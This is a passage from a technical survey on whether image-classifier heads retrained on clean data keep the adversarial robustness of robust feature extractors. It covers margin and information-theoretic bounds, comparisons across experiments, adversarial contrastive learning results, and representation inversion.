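The second and third heads give the same label on every natural image, so tests on natural images can't distinguish them. Any weight on $z_2$ between 1 and 1.6 gives 95% natural and 76% robust accuracy, while any weight above 1.6 gives the same natural accuracy but 0% robust accuracy. Logistic regression sets the weight above 1.6 because its loss depends on how well-judged the confidence is as well as whether the label is right, and $z_2$ warrants more confidence than $z_1$. Ilyas and colleagues found that whole networks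 trained on natural images similarly used non-robust features even though robust ones were available.

In this example, a small difference between extractors can greatly change robust accuracy. If the attacker could shift $z_2$ by only 1.3 instead of 1.5, the same logistic head would keep 76% robust accuracy. Features in real networks take many values, so their robustness should change more gradually. Still, the example shows how natural training of the head could be harmless on one robust network and damaging on another.

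The attacker can move the two features by a combined distance of 1.51, which is greater than every distance in the table. The simpler condition, which uses only the size of the displacement, therefore can't guarantee that any of the heads is robust, even though the attacker can never change the first head's prediction.

### How tight the margin bounds are in practice

Nern and colleagues proved the margin condition for any number of classes. Let $W_y$ and $W_j$ be the head's weights for the predicted class $y$ and another class $j$. The prediction stays the same under every permitted attack if

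$$D(x) \le \min_{j \ne y} \frac{|s_y(x) - s_j(x)|}{\|W_y - W_j\|_2}$$

where $s_y$ and $s_j$ are the two class scores. The theorem requires a linear head but makes no assumption about how anyone trained the head or the extractor. It guarantees only that the prediction won't change, so a wrong answer can meet the condition too.

Their other theorem limits how much an attack can raise the average loss. With probability at least $1-\rho$,

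$$\mathcal{L}_{adv} - \mathcal{L} \;\le\; C_1\, L(W)\, \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} D(x_i) \;+\; C_2 \sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\rho)}{2n}}$$

Here $C_1$ limits how fast the loss can change with the scores, $L(W)$ measures the size of the head's weights, and $C_2$ is an upper limit on the loss. For the usual cross-entropy loss, $C_1$ is 2 and $L(W)$ is the length of the longest row of $W$. The last term accounts for having only $n$ images. It assumes that the images are independent samples drawn after the classifier was fixed, so the head's training images can't be used. With 10,000 test images and 95% confidence, this term is about $0.014\,C_2$. It disappears if we ask only about those $n$ images.

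Nern's team tested both results on heads trained on clean data, using 20-step PGD. The ℓ∞ budget was 8/255 for the extractor from CIFAR-100 and 1/255 for the one from ImageNet. In the table, the "allowed" loss increase is the first term of the bound, calculated from their measurements.

| Extractor → task | Average displacement | Loss increase: measured / allowed | Robust accuracy | Images that meet the margin condition |
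|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 → CIFAR-10 | 0.98 | 0.74 / 8.6 | 42.2% | 13.4% |
| CIFAR-100 → Fashion-MNIST | 2.11 | 0.80 / 19.4 | 56.2% | 10.1% |
| CIFAR-100 → Intel Image | 1.05 | 0.47 / 6.5 | 56.8% | 26.3% |
| ImageNet → CIFAR-10 | 15.7 | 4.14 / 59.7 | 16% | 0.1% |
| ImageNet → Fashion-MNIST | 53.2 | 9.40 / 213 | 0% | 0% |
| ImageNet → Intel Image | 2.75 | 0.14 / 7.7 | 85.3% | 56.2% |

Both bounds held, but they were loose. The loss bound allowed increases 12 to 55 times larger than the measured ones. Every image that met the margin condition kept its label under attack, but many robust images didn't meet it. On CIFAR-10 with the CIFAR-100 extractor, less than a third of the robust images did. Meeting the condition doesn't strictly guarantee robustness either, because PGD can underestimate the displacement.

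A small displacement is therefore a good sign, but a large one doesn't mean that the head will fail. The CIFAR-100 extractor's features moved about twice as far on Fashion-MNIST as on CIFAR-10, yet 67% of the Fashion-MNIST head's correct predictions stayed correct under attack, compared with 60% for the CIFAR-10 head.

In an appendix experiment, Nern's team enlarged CIFAR-10 images to 128 pixels a side, instead of the usual 256, before passing them to the ImageNet extractor. The average displacement fell by about a fifth, from 15.7 to 12.7, but robust accuracy rose from 16% to 57%. The margin condition covered just 0.2% of images at the smaller size. Something other than the total displacement must explain most of the improvement, such as the direction in which the features moved or the margins of the new head.

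Nern and colleagues also recommend keeping the head's weights small, since $L(W)$ appears in the loss bound. With a penalty on large weights, the longest row of $W$ for CIFAR-10 on the CIFAR-100 extractor shrank from 4.4 to 2.1, and the attack raised the loss by 0.46 instead of 0.74. This is weak evidence of better robustness, because halving all of a head's weights halves its scores, which can reduce the loss increase without changing any label, with or without an attack. Such rescaling doesn't affect the margin condition. The comparison gives only losses, and they would have needed to report robust accuracy for the penalised heads to show that the penalty made decisions safer.

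### A limit on the best possible head

We can use the margin condition to tell when a particular head is safe. Zhu and colleagues asked how robust any head on a given representation could be, including heads with many layers.

Their theorem uses mutual information, written $I(X;Z)$, which measures how much knowing the features reduces uncertainty about the image. An attacker can change the whole collection of images by moving each one within the budget. The representation vulnerability, $\mathrm{RV}_\epsilon$, is the largest drop in mutual information that such changes can cause. If all $K$ classes are equally common, then for every head

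$$\text{robust accuracy} \;\le\; \frac{I(X;Z) - \mathrm{RV}_\epsilon + \log 2}{\log K}$$

The difference $I(X;Z) - \mathrm{RV}_\epsilon$ is the mutual information left in the worst case. If it is low, no head can be robust. A robust head may exist when it is high, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that one does or that natural training would find it.

On CIFAR-10, Zhu's team estimated the worst-case information of various networks and compared the resulting upper bound on robust accuracy with the accuracy measured under PGD. For adversarially trained networks, the bound was about 75% and the measured accuracy around 50%. For standard networks, the bound was about 30% and the accuracy close to zero. They call the bound reasonably tight, but with ten classes it can't go below 30% even if the features contain no information about the image, because $\log 2 / \log 10$ is 0.30.

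They also measured worst-case information at the class scores, where the only "head" left is the step that picks the highest score. We can learn little from this about the latent features one layer earlier. With ten classes, the theorem's limit on accuracy reaches 100% once the worst-case information is 1.61 (in natural-logarithm units). Their best robust network had 1.08 at its class scores. Its latent features should contain far more than 1.61, because images can largely be reconstructed from the latent features of robust networks, and the theorem would then set no limit below 100%.

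The paper has one result that holds in both directions, for data drawn from two overlapping Gaussian clouds. Low vulnerability guarantees that the best head loses little accuracy under attack, and high vulnerability guarantees that it loses a lot. But the representation in that model is a single number, 1 or −1, which a head can only keep or reverse. The model therefore leaves out the difficulty with new heads on real networks, which comes from having hundreds of features to weigh against one another.

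A head trained on clean examples can be much less robust than the best head for the same representation. Zhu's team trained a representation to keep its worst-case information high. On CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained linear head on that representation had 25.15% robust accuracy, compared with 10.98% for a clean-trained one.

### When each hidden unit responds to one feature

*Better Representations via Adversarial Training in Pre-Training* comes closest to proving that a head trained on clean data inherits robustness. Its theory assumes that every image is a rotated mixture of $d$ underlying features plus a little noise. Each image contains only about $k$ of these features, where $k$ is much smaller than $d$, and the label depends on a weighted sum of the features. The network has one hidden layer, and each hidden unit outputs zero unless its input is strong enough.

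A hidden unit is "purified" if it responds to a single underlying feature. Purification helps because an attacker can't exploit a unit that is switched off, and if every unit is purified, only the units for features present in the image are on. A unit that mixes several features switches on when any of them is present, and the attacker can then exploit the others too.

Let $\theta$ be the weights that connect the underlying features to the label, and $\theta_{\mathcal{X}}$ the part of $\theta$ for the features present in a given image. Under an ℓ2 attack with a small budget, the rise in loss is proportional to a factor between $\|\theta_{\mathcal{X}}\|_2$ and $\|\theta\|_2$. The factor equals the lower norm when the units are pure and the higher norm when every unit is on. With 1,000 underlying features, ten of them present and all weights equal to 1, the two norms are about 3.2 and 31.6,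 a tenfold difference.

Natural training does not push units to become pure, because pure and mixed units can predict natural data equally well. In a simulation of contrastive learning, for example, going from one feature per unit to ten barely changed the loss on unlike pairs of natural inputs (0.740 versus 0.742), but raised it from 0.829 to 0.987 under attack.

The inheritance result compares two kinds of pretraining, each followed by a new head trained on clean data. Pretraining that minimises the natural loss may produce an extractor on which the new head is far from robust. If pretraining minimises the adversarial loss and every hidden unit is pure, the attack raises the new head's loss only by an amount of order $\epsilon\sqrt{k}$.

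The phrase "every hidden unit" matters because the companion theorem shows only that adversarial training purifies nearly all of them. During pretraining, the output weights are all fixed at 1, so a few mixed units do little harm. A new head can have different weights, and the result doesn't rule out one that relies heavily on the mixed units.

A more basic limitation is that the theory assumes all the underlying features are equally hard to attack, with similar sizes, similar importance for the label and the same exposure to changes in the image. Fragility then comes only from mixing features. This rules out by assumption a feature like $z_2$, which is highly predictive and easy to reverse however cleanly a unit isolates it, yet the mixed view claims that robust networks contain such features. The result also depends on sparsity, because purification would bring no benefit if every feature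 were present in every image.

The paper supports its claim that real networks become purified by showing that the first-layer filters of a ResNet-18 have fewer colours after adversarial training. But a new head takes its input from the last layer before the output, and simpler first-layer filters don't show that each unit in that later layer responds to one feature.

The paper's transfer results are also less encouraging than its theory. Even when both pretraining and the new task used CIFAR-10, the clean-trained head's robust accuracy was 6.6 points below the original network's 49.5%. When pretraining used a different dataset, much less robustness carried over to CIFAR-10.

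| Pretraining data | Adversarial pretraining | Clean-trained head on CIFAR-10: natural / robust |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Supervised | 84.7% / 42.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | Contrastive | 83.1% / 39.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | Supervised | 64.9% / 10.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | Contrastive | 74.9% / 18.5% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | Supervised | 32.3% / 13.1% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | Contrastive | 77.4% / 15.0% |

These heads were more robust than heads on standard extractors, which scored at most 0.5%. But giving every image the same label would score 10%, so the supervised CIFAR-100 extractor transferred very little robustness. The theory allows the new task to have different labels and a different mix of features, provided that the same rotation turns those features into images. Transfer may have been weak because natural image datasets don't share underlying features in this way, or because the units aren't pure enough. The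 experiments don't distinguish between these explanations.

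## Does the way the new head is trained decide the result?

Shafahi and colleagues retrained the heads of two robust networks on natural images and saw no loss of robustness. Carletti and colleagues did much the same with nineteen networks, and eighteen lost some robustness. The margin condition allows both results, because training on natural images isn't designed to produce the margins that a head needs under attack. To explain why the results differ, we have to look at other differences between the experiments.

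| | Shafahi and colleagues | Carletti and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Norm and budget | ℓ∞, 8/255 | ℓ2, 0.5 to 5 |
| Networks | Wide-ResNet 32-10 (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100) | ResNet-18 (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100); three ResNets (ImageNet) |
| Length of head training | 20,000 steps | 15 epochs |
| Learning rate of head | 0.001 | Not stated |
| Last batch normalisation | Reset and retrained with the head in one run | Weights frozen |
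| Attack | PGD-20 | PGD-20, step size 1 |
| Change in robust accuracy | None, or a slight rise | From +0.6 to −14.1 points |

### Where the two experiments agree

The two experiments nearly agree at small budgets. The next table shows what share of the original robust accuracy the new heads trained by Carletti's team kept.

| ℓ2 budget | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | ImageNet, ResNet-50 |
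|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 98% | 102% | 98% |
| 1 | 91% | 95% | |
| 2 | 61% | 62% | |
| 3 | 38% | 42% | 89% |
| 4 | 30% | 26% | |
| 5 | | | 80% |

It isn't clear where the networks of Shafahi's team belong on this scale. Changing every value of a CIFAR image by 8/255 gives a change with an ℓ2 length of 1.74, which would put them between the second and third rows, where losses are already visible. But resisting every ℓ2 change of that length is harder, because the attacker may also concentrate the change on a few pixels. Natural accuracy suggests a smaller equivalent budget. Their CIFAR-10 network had a natural accuracy of 87.25%, close to the 88.34% of the ResNet-18 at ε = 0.5, and their CIFAR-100 network falls between the ResNet-18s at 0.5 and 1. The new heads on those three ResNet-18s lost at most 1.1 points. This comparison probably understates the budget of the team's networks, since they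 are wider and should have higher natural accuracy than a ResNet-18 at any given budget.

The budget therefore explains much of the disagreement, plausibly because a larger budget leaves the new head more errors to correct. At ε = 3, the original CIFAR-10 classifier mislabels four in ten natural images, and a head trained on natural images can use fragile features to correct some of those errors. At ε = 0.5, the original classifier leaves few errors to correct.

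Architecture probably matters less. On ImageNet at ε = 3, networks of different widths all lost about four points. Retraining the batch normalisation should have lowered the robustness Shafahi's team measured, because it let natural training change another 1,280 parameters (a scale and a shift for each of 640 channels). Batch normalisation also keeps running averages of the activations, which many training programs update even when the weights are frozen. In a robust network these averages come from attacked images, so training a head on natural images could shift all the latent features slightly. Neither team reports whether they held the averages fixed in these experiments.

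### How the training schedule alone can change the outcome

Shafahi's team trained their heads for longer than Carletti's team did, about 51 epochs if they used batches of 128, as they did elsewhere in the paper. But they used a low learning rate, which can keep a head from relying on fragile features.

The two-neuron example makes this concrete. Suppose we fit its head by gradient descent on the squared error, starting from zero weights. After $k$ steps at learning rate $\eta$, the head has learned this fraction of its final weight along a latent direction with variance $\lambda$:

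$$1 - e^{-\eta k \lambda}$$

The robust signal lies mostly along a direction with variance 2.17, and the fragile one along a direction with variance 0.0017. With $\eta = 0.001$ and 20,000 steps, the head learns all of the weight on the first direction and 3% of the weight on the second. It then classifies 90% of images correctly, with or without an attack. With $\eta = 0.1$ and 5,900 steps (15 epochs in batches of 128), it learns 62% of the second weight, and classifies every natural image correctly and every attacked image incorrectly. The change happens when $\eta k$, the learning rate times the number of steps, reaches about 335. Shafahi's team used momentum, which typically speeds up learning about tenfold, but that would only raise their $\eta k$ from 20 to 200.

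The example shows only that the schedule could matter. Real latent features have different variances, and Carletti's team began training their CIFAR networks at a learning rate of 0.1 but may have used a lower rate for the new heads. The schedule can't easily explain why their losses grew with the budget, because they presumably trained all the heads in the same way.

Retraining the heads of both teams' networks on both schedules, and measuring robust accuracy after every epoch, would separate the explanations. If the drop in robust accuracy depended on the schedule, the low learning rate would have protected Shafahi's heads, but if it depended on the network, the budget or the norm would be responsible. Testing robust networks with several ℓ∞ budgets would then separate the effect of the budget from that of the norm. Carletti and colleagues already had suitable ImageNet networks, with five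 ℓ∞ budgets from 0.5 to 8 (on the 0–255 scale).

### What training on attacked images can recover in principle

An adversarially trained head on a frozen extractor solves

$$\min_{W,b}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} L\big(W f(x+\delta) + b,\; y\big)\right]$$

Adversarially training the new head is a much easier optimisation problem than adversarially training a whole network. For any fixed change $\delta$, the cross-entropy loss is a convex function of $W$ and $b$. The adversarial loss is the maximum of these functions over $\delta$, so it is also convex and has no poor local minima where training could get stuck.

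The network's original head is one of the candidates, so the best new head must do at least as well on worst-case training loss. It may still have lower robust accuracy on test images, because PGD only approximates the worst-case loss and a low training loss doesn't guarantee good test results. Even so, it's hard to see why a new head trained on attacked images should do much worse than the original.

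The way a head is trained does decide the result, within the limits that the extractor sets. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 3, the network's original linear head has 22.85% robust accuracy, but natural training produced a new head with 8.71%. The large losses that Carletti's team measured therefore don't reflect a limit of the features.

### Both kinds of head on the same features

The best direct comparisons come from self-supervised learning, where researchers pretrain an extractor without labels. The extractor has no original head, so they have to train one. Several teams have reported results for both clean-trained and adversarially trained heads.

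Kim, Tack and Hwang (2020), in *Adversarial Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning*, introduced a method called RoCL. It builds on contrastive learning, which makes altered copies of each image by cropping and recolouring, then trains the extractor to give copies of the same image similar features. For a copy with features $z$, the loss is

$$-\log \frac{\sum_{p} \exp\left(\mathrm{sim}(z, z_p)/\tau\right)}{\sum_{p} \exp\left(\mathrm{sim}(z, z_p)/\tau\right) + \sum_{n} \exp\left(\mathrm{sim}(z, z_n)/\tau\right)}$$

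where $z_p$ are features of other copies of the same image, $z_n$ are features of different images, sim is the cosine similarity and $\tau$ is a constant. (A small extra network, which is discarded after pretraining, computes these features from the extractor's output.) RoCL runs PGD to raise this loss, so that the attacked copy resembles other images, and then trains the extractor to bring it back towards the original.

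With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, a clean-trained head on RoCL features had 83.71% natural accuracy and 40.27% robust accuracy under PGD-20 at 8/255. Training the head adversarially raised robust accuracy to 47.69% and lowered natural accuracy to 80.43%. With a ResNet-50, it raised robust accuracy by only 1.8 points and lowered natural accuracy by 5.2. The gain didn't carry over reliably to other kinds of attack. Against ℓ2 attacks, the adversarially trained head did about two points better than the clean-trained one on the ResNet-18, but three to four points worse on the ResNet-50. Against ℓ1 attacks, which limit the sum of all the changes, it did slightly worse on the ResNet-18 and up to five points worse on the ResNet-50.

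In *When Does Contrastive Learning Preserve Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Finetuning?*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2021) designed a method, AdvCL, to make adversarial training of the head unnecessary. AdvCL attacks the whole image instead of a cropped copy and adds another copy containing the image's fine detail. It also groups the images into clusters and trains the extractor to predict an attacked image's cluster, which is closer to the later task of predicting its class. Training the head adversarially instead of on clean images raised accuracy under PGD-20 by 1.6 points on AdvCL features, compared with 3.6 on RoCL features and 2.4 on those of a supervised robust network. The researchers concluded that AdvCL's features were already good enough for a clean-trained head.

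However, PGD made these networks look more robust than they were. Under PGD-20, the clean-trained head on AdvCL features scored 50.45%, more than the 49.89% of a supervised robust network after full adversarial fine-tuning. Under AutoAttack, the AdvCL network scored 42.57% and the supervised one 46.19%. The clean-trained head on RoCL features fell from 39.54% under PGD-20 to 28.38% under AutoAttack.

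*Rethinking the Effect of Data Augmentation in Adversarial Contrastive Learning* (2023) repeated the comparison using AutoAttack and introduced a method called DynACL. ACL is an earlier method that trains on clean and attacked copies together. All the networks in the table are ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, and each cell gives natural accuracy, then robust accuracy.

| Pretraining | Clean-trained head | Adversarially trained head | Full adversarial fine-tuning |
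|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised adversarial training | 84.35% / 46.23% | 83.22% / 47.00% | 80.23% / 48.96% |
| RoCL | 77.90% / 26.12% | 75.62% / 29.69% | 78.51% / 45.02% |
| ACL | 79.32% / 37.62% | 76.57% / 40.91% | 82.11% / 49.46% |
| AdvCL, clusters from CIFAR-10 features | 73.23% / 37.46% | 73.15% / 37.28% | 82.31% / 48.58% |
| AdvCL, clusters from ImageNet features | 80.85% / 42.57% | 79.41% / 42.54% | 83.27% / 49.97% |
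| DynACL | 77.41% / 45.04% | 72.87% / 45.72% | 81.84% / 50.54% |
| DynACL++ | 79.81% / 46.46% | 78.84% / 47.95% | 81.94% / 50.31% |

On average, training the head on attacked images raised robust accuracy by 1.4 points and lowered natural accuracy by 1.9. It brought no gain on AdvCL features, and on DynACL features it raised robust accuracy by 0.7 points and lowered natural accuracy by 4.5. The "clean-trained" head in the supervised row may be the network's original head rather than a newly trained one, because the same paper gives identical figures for the supervised network itself.

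RoCL and ACL features gained most from an adversarially trained head. The DynACL paper suggests that clean-trained heads on such features were less robust than the supervised network because contrastive learning needs heavy cropping and recolouring. With these alterations, the extractor learns to resist attacks on images unlike the test images. DynACL starts with strong alterations and gradually removes them during training. This raised AutoAttack accuracy with a clean-trained head 7.4 points above ACL's, more than twice what ACL gained from an adversarially trained head.

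*Enhancing Adversarial Contrastive Learning via Adversarial Invariant Regularization* (2023) gives the most careful measurements. It covers four extractors on each of three datasets, the third being STL-10, which has larger images and ten classes. Each result is the median of three runs of head training. The adversarially trained head was more robust under AutoAttack in all twelve cases, by 0.6 to 3.2 points (1.7 on average). The standard deviation of robust accuracy between runs was at most 0.16 points, so these gains are real, though small. Natural accuracy fell in ten cases, and by 1.2 points on average.

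These networks have the same ℓ∞ budget as those of Shafahi's team, and a new head trained on clean data loses little robustness. This supports the optimistic view for this budget and the original dataset. Other training methods leave a larger gap, such as the five to seven points in *Better Representations via Adversarial Training in Pre-Training*.

Natural accuracy also depends on the details of head training. In the two 2023 papers, DynACL extractors with clean-trained heads had almost identical robust accuracy (45.04% and 45.05%), but their natural accuracies were two points apart. A loss of one or two points is therefore a rough estimate.

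### A new dataset makes the head matter more

The choice of head mattered more when researchers moved the same extractors to another dataset. This table, from *Enhancing Adversarial Contrastive Learning via Adversarial Invariant Regularization*, again gives natural accuracy and robust accuracy under AutoAttack.

| Source → target | Pretraining | Clean-trained head | Adversarially trained head | Full adversarial fine-tuning |
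|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 → CIFAR-100 | ACL | 32.61% / 9.98% | 28.58% / 11.09% | 56.05% / 22.67% |
| CIFAR-10 → CIFAR-100 | DynACL | 27.66% / 11.01% | 24.14% / 11.92% | 55.61% / 24.17% |
| CIFAR-10 → STL-10 | ACL | 56.53% / 25.41% | 51.71% / 27.17% | 61.41% / 32.66% |
| CIFAR-10 → STL-10 | DynACL | 52.45% / 28.52% | 49.53% / 29.13% | 63.29% / 35.25% |
| CIFAR-100 → CIFAR-10 | ACL | 60.90% / 18.72% | 57.35% / 26.92% | 75.19% / 44.07% |
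| CIFAR-100 → CIFAR-10 | DynACL | 59.12% / 25.23% | 56.09% / 28.92% | 77.92% / 47.40% |
| CIFAR-100 → STL-10 | ACL | 46.19% / 21.77% | 45.40% / 24.46% | 56.16% / 28.76% |
| CIFAR-100 → STL-10 | DynACL | 47.54% / 23.17% | 45.70% / 26.24% | 58.35% / 31.17% |

Training the head adversarially raised robust accuracy by an average of 2.9 points and lowered natural accuracy by 2.1 points, counting two extractors that the table omits. The largest gain was 8.2 points, from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10. Hua and colleagues found a difference of about 15 points when they moved a robust ImageNet transformer to CIFAR-10, but they measured it with PGD-10, and the adversarially trained head scored considerably lower under AutoAttack.

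The way the head is trained can also distort comparisons between extractors. In transfer from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10, DynACL beats ACL by 6.5 points with clean-trained heads but by only 2.0 with adversarially trained ones. Most of the larger gap came from how clean training used the extractors' features.

*Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (2025) recommends linear probing as a reliable test of a pretrained model's robustness on new tasks. In its tests, models that lost more accuracy under attack on ImageNet also tended to lose more with linear heads on new datasets. MoCo v3, one of the more robust models, lost 54% of its accuracy under one attack on ImageNet and 56% on the new tasks. This is good evidence that linear probing can rank ordinary pretrained networks by robustness. But for robust extractors, a test that used only heads trained on clean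 data could not separate the quality of the features from the effects of head training.

Hua and colleagues found that training the head on attacked images hardly helps an ordinary extractor. *An Empirical Study of Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff and Training Efficiency in Self-Supervised Learning* (2025) instead combined features from several crops of each image, and found that extractors pretrained without attacks remained vulnerable.

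Another option is to evaluate the extractor without a head. Petrov and Kwiatkowska (2022), in *Robustness of Unsupervised Representation Learning without Labels*, define the breakaway risk, which needs no labels either. They attack an image $x$ to move its features as far as possible, then check whether they are now closer to those of another randomly chosen image $x'$:

$$\Pr_{x,x'}\left[\,d\big(f(\hat{x}), f(x')\big) < d\big(f(\hat{x}), f(x)\big)\right]$$

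Here $\hat{x}$ is the attacked image and $d$ is a measure of distance. Unlike the plain displacement, the breakaway risk doesn't depend on the scale of the features. But it gives only one number per extractor, so it can't predict how robust a particular head will be. In the two-neuron example, the breakaway risk is 9%, while the two heads have robust accuracies of 90% and 0%.

### Starting the head well before training the whole network

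With a frozen extractor, the head's starting weights matter little if training runs long enough, because the problem is convex. They matter more in full fine-tuning, where the extractor changes too. The loss reaches the extractor through the head:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z} = W^\top (p - e_y)$$

where $p$ is the vector of class probabilities and $e_y$ has a 1 for the right class and 0 elsewhere. If $W$ is random, the first updates push the features in random directions and can damage a good extractor before the head has learned anything.

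Hua and colleagues therefore first train a linear head on attacked images with the extractor frozen, then adversarially fine-tune the whole network. They call this Robust Linear Initialization. Starting from a head trained on clean images would also avoid the random updates, but that head may depend on fragile features that adversarial fine-tuning then has to suppress.

DynACL++ starts its adversarial training from a clean-trained head. After DynACL pretraining, it groups the images into clusters, trains a linear head on natural images to predict the cluster, and then adversarially trains the head and extractor together for about 25 epochs. A new clean-trained head on the resulting extractor had 1.4 points more robust accuracy and 2.4 points more natural accuracy than one on DynACL features. The experiments did not compare this starting head with another, so the improvement may come entirely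 from the extra adversarial training.

A good starting head helps only if the extractor beneath it is already robust. In Ngnawé and colleagues' 2025 experiments with standard vision transformers, the extractor itself still had to become robust, and gradually raising the attack budget prevented failure.

In *Enhancing Adversarial Contrastive Learning via Adversarial Invariant Regularization*, training the head adversarially improved robust accuracy much less than adversarially fine-tuning the whole network. On CIFAR-10, the ACL network had 37.4% robust accuracy with a clean-trained head on the frozen extractor. An adversarially trained head added 3.2 points, about a quarter of the 12.0 that full fine-tuning added. It also lowered natural accuracy by 2.7 points, while full fine-tuning raised it by 3.9. For DynACL, the adversarially trained head added 0.6 points of robust accuracy and full fine-tuning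 added 5.5. In transfer from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10, that head's gain was about a third of full fine-tuning's for ACL and a sixth for DynACL.

STL-10 was an exception when it was also the pretraining dataset. In that case, the adversarially trained head on DynACL features had 47.69% robust accuracy, two points more than full fine-tuning. STL-10 has only 5,000 labelled training images, probably too few to improve an extractor that had already learned from many more unlabelled images.

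## What a robust model's activations contain

A head can use only the information that reaches it, no matter how it is trained. Several teams have therefore studied what a robust network's latent features contain, mostly by reconstructing images from them.

### Rebuilding an image from its latent features

Representation inversion is a search for an image that has a given set of latent features. A researcher picks a target image $x_2$ and a starting image $x_1$, which can be another photograph or random noise. Gradient descent then changes the pixels of $x_1$ until its features match the target's:

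$$\min_{\delta}\; \left\| f(x_1+\delta) - f(x_2) \right\|_2$$

The network's weights stay fixed, and in the basic version nothing limits the size of the change $\delta$.

Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, inverted the features of ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet and Restricted ImageNet. They altered a starting image to bring its latent features as close as possible to those of a target image. With an ordinary network, the result usually still looked like the starting image, even though its features almost matched the target's. With a network adversarially trained on ℓ2 attacks, the result looked like the target whichever image they started from. The match was not exact, but the main shapes and colours were right. Inverting the robust network's features also worked for pictures of things it had not been trained to classify,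 and for structured random patterns.

Engstrom's team also tried raising a single latent feature as far as possible. In the robust network, this produced recognisable shapes, and a given feature produced the same kind of shape from different starting images. In the ordinary network, it mostly produced patterns that people could not interpret.

They then repeated the inversion with a limit on how far the image could move from its starting point. The ordinary network's features came close to the target's after a small change to the image. The robust network's features came close only when the limit was much larger than the one used in training.

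### How much inversion reveals about robustness

Inversion with a limit is closely related to the displacement test. Let $m_r$ be the smallest distance to the target's features that a change of size $r$ can achieve, and $D_r$ the largest displacement for the same budget. By the triangle inequality,

$$D_r(x_1) \;\ge\; \left\| f(x_1) - f(x_2) \right\|_2 - m_r$$

For the ordinary network, $m_r$ was close to zero even at a small $r$. An attacker can therefore move its features from those of one photograph almost all the way to those of an unrelated one, so the network clearly fails the displacement test. For the robust network, $m_r$ stayed large, and the inequality is not very informative. Its features may still move a long way in some direction that doesn't lead to the target, or PGD may have missed a better solution. The inversion result therefore makes it plausible that the robust network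 passes the displacement test, but doesn't prove it.

Inversion is even less informative about new heads. In the two-neuron example, an attacker can reduce the distance between typical features of the two classes by only about 5%. The extractor therefore looks very robust when judged by inversion, but the fragile head on top of it misclassifies every attacked image.

An appendix to *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, by Ang Li, Yifei Wang and colleagues, shows how much the two kinds of attack can differ on a real network without adversarial training. Their CIFAR-10 classifier had 78.51% natural accuracy. An attack that pushed the latent features as far as possible from their natural position reduced this to 33.20%, while an attack on the classification loss reduced it to 0.78%.

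Judging inverted images by eye can also miss fragile features, which are often patterns too faint for a person to notice. A good likeness shows only that the latent features encode the target's visible content.

### A training set made from robust activations

Ilyas and colleagues used inversion to build the "robust" version of CIFAR-10. For each training image, they started from another training image chosen at random and ran 1,000 steps of gradient descent to make its features in a robust ResNet-50 match those of the original. They gave the resulting image the original's label. Because the starting image was random, anything left over from it should be uncorrelated with that label.

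They then trained new networks on these images without adversarial training and tested the networks on the original test set. As a control, they did the same with images made by inverting the activations of an ordinary network.

| Training method and images | Natural accuracy | Robust, ℓ2 0.25 | Robust, ℓ2 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
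| Ordinary, images inverted from an ordinary network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary, images inverted from a robust network | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| The same, but starting from random noise | 84.10% | 48.27% | 29.40% |

The control makes this a strong result because the same procedure gave similar natural accuracy with both source networks, but only the robust source produced a network with any robustness. Ilyas's team attacked the new network with up to 2,500 PGD steps and 1,000 steps with the Carlini and Wagner loss, and accuracy levelled off as the steps increased. They got the same results when the new network's architecture differed from the source's.

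Still, most of the robustness did not carry over. At a budget of 0.5, the adversarially trained network kept 78% of its correct answers under attack, while the network trained on inverted images kept 26%. Ilyas and colleagues traced the gap partly to ordinary overfitting and partly to a mismatch between inverted and real images, since the second network was more robust on inverted test images than on real ones.

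Another possible cause is that the method treats all the activations before the last layer as robust features. If some are fragile but have little weight in the original head, inversion will copy them into the new images too.

This can happen even if every neuron is robust on its own. Ilyas and colleagues wanted each feature $\varphi$ in the robust network to keep its correlation with the label, $\mathbb{E}[y \cdot \varphi(x)]$, and every other feature to have none. The two conditions can't both hold in general, because expectation is linear. If two neurons keep their correlations, so does their difference. In the two-neuron example, an inverted image that matches $z_1$ and $z_2$ also matches $z_1 - z_2$, which is the fragile signal $t$. A network trained on such images could learn to rely on $t$ alone.

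Their own mathematical model also suggests that robust classifiers turn fragile features down without discarding them. The model has two classes of data drawn from Gaussian clouds with means $\mu$ and $-\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$. The best natural classifier weights the inputs by $\Sigma^{-1}\mu$. Under adversarial training with a small ℓ2 budget, the classifier still learns the correct $\mu$, but it replaces $\Sigma$ with

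$$\Sigma_r = \tfrac{1}{2}\Sigma + \tfrac{1}{\lambda} I + \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{\lambda}\Sigma + \tfrac{1}{4}\Sigma^2}$$

where $\lambda$ falls as the budget grows. (Ilyas's team solved a slightly relaxed version of the problem.)

A robust input with mean 1 and variance 1 predicts the class as well as a fragile input with mean 0.1 and variance 0.01. The natural classifier gives the fragile input ten times the weight to make up for its smaller size, so both contribute equally to the score on average. With $\lambda = 10$, the weights become 0.84 and 0.73, and the fragile input's average contribution is only 9% of the robust input's. The fragile input is still present, though, and refitting the weights on natural data will restore its full contribution.

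However, the new network's low robustness doesn't prove that the robust network's activations were fragile. The new network learns from pixels, so it can pick up any pattern that correlates with the labels, including faint ones that gradient descent created by accident. It may also have weaknesses that removing fragile features from the training data would not fix, like the "adversarial bugs" in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*.

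### Four ways of learning from the same images

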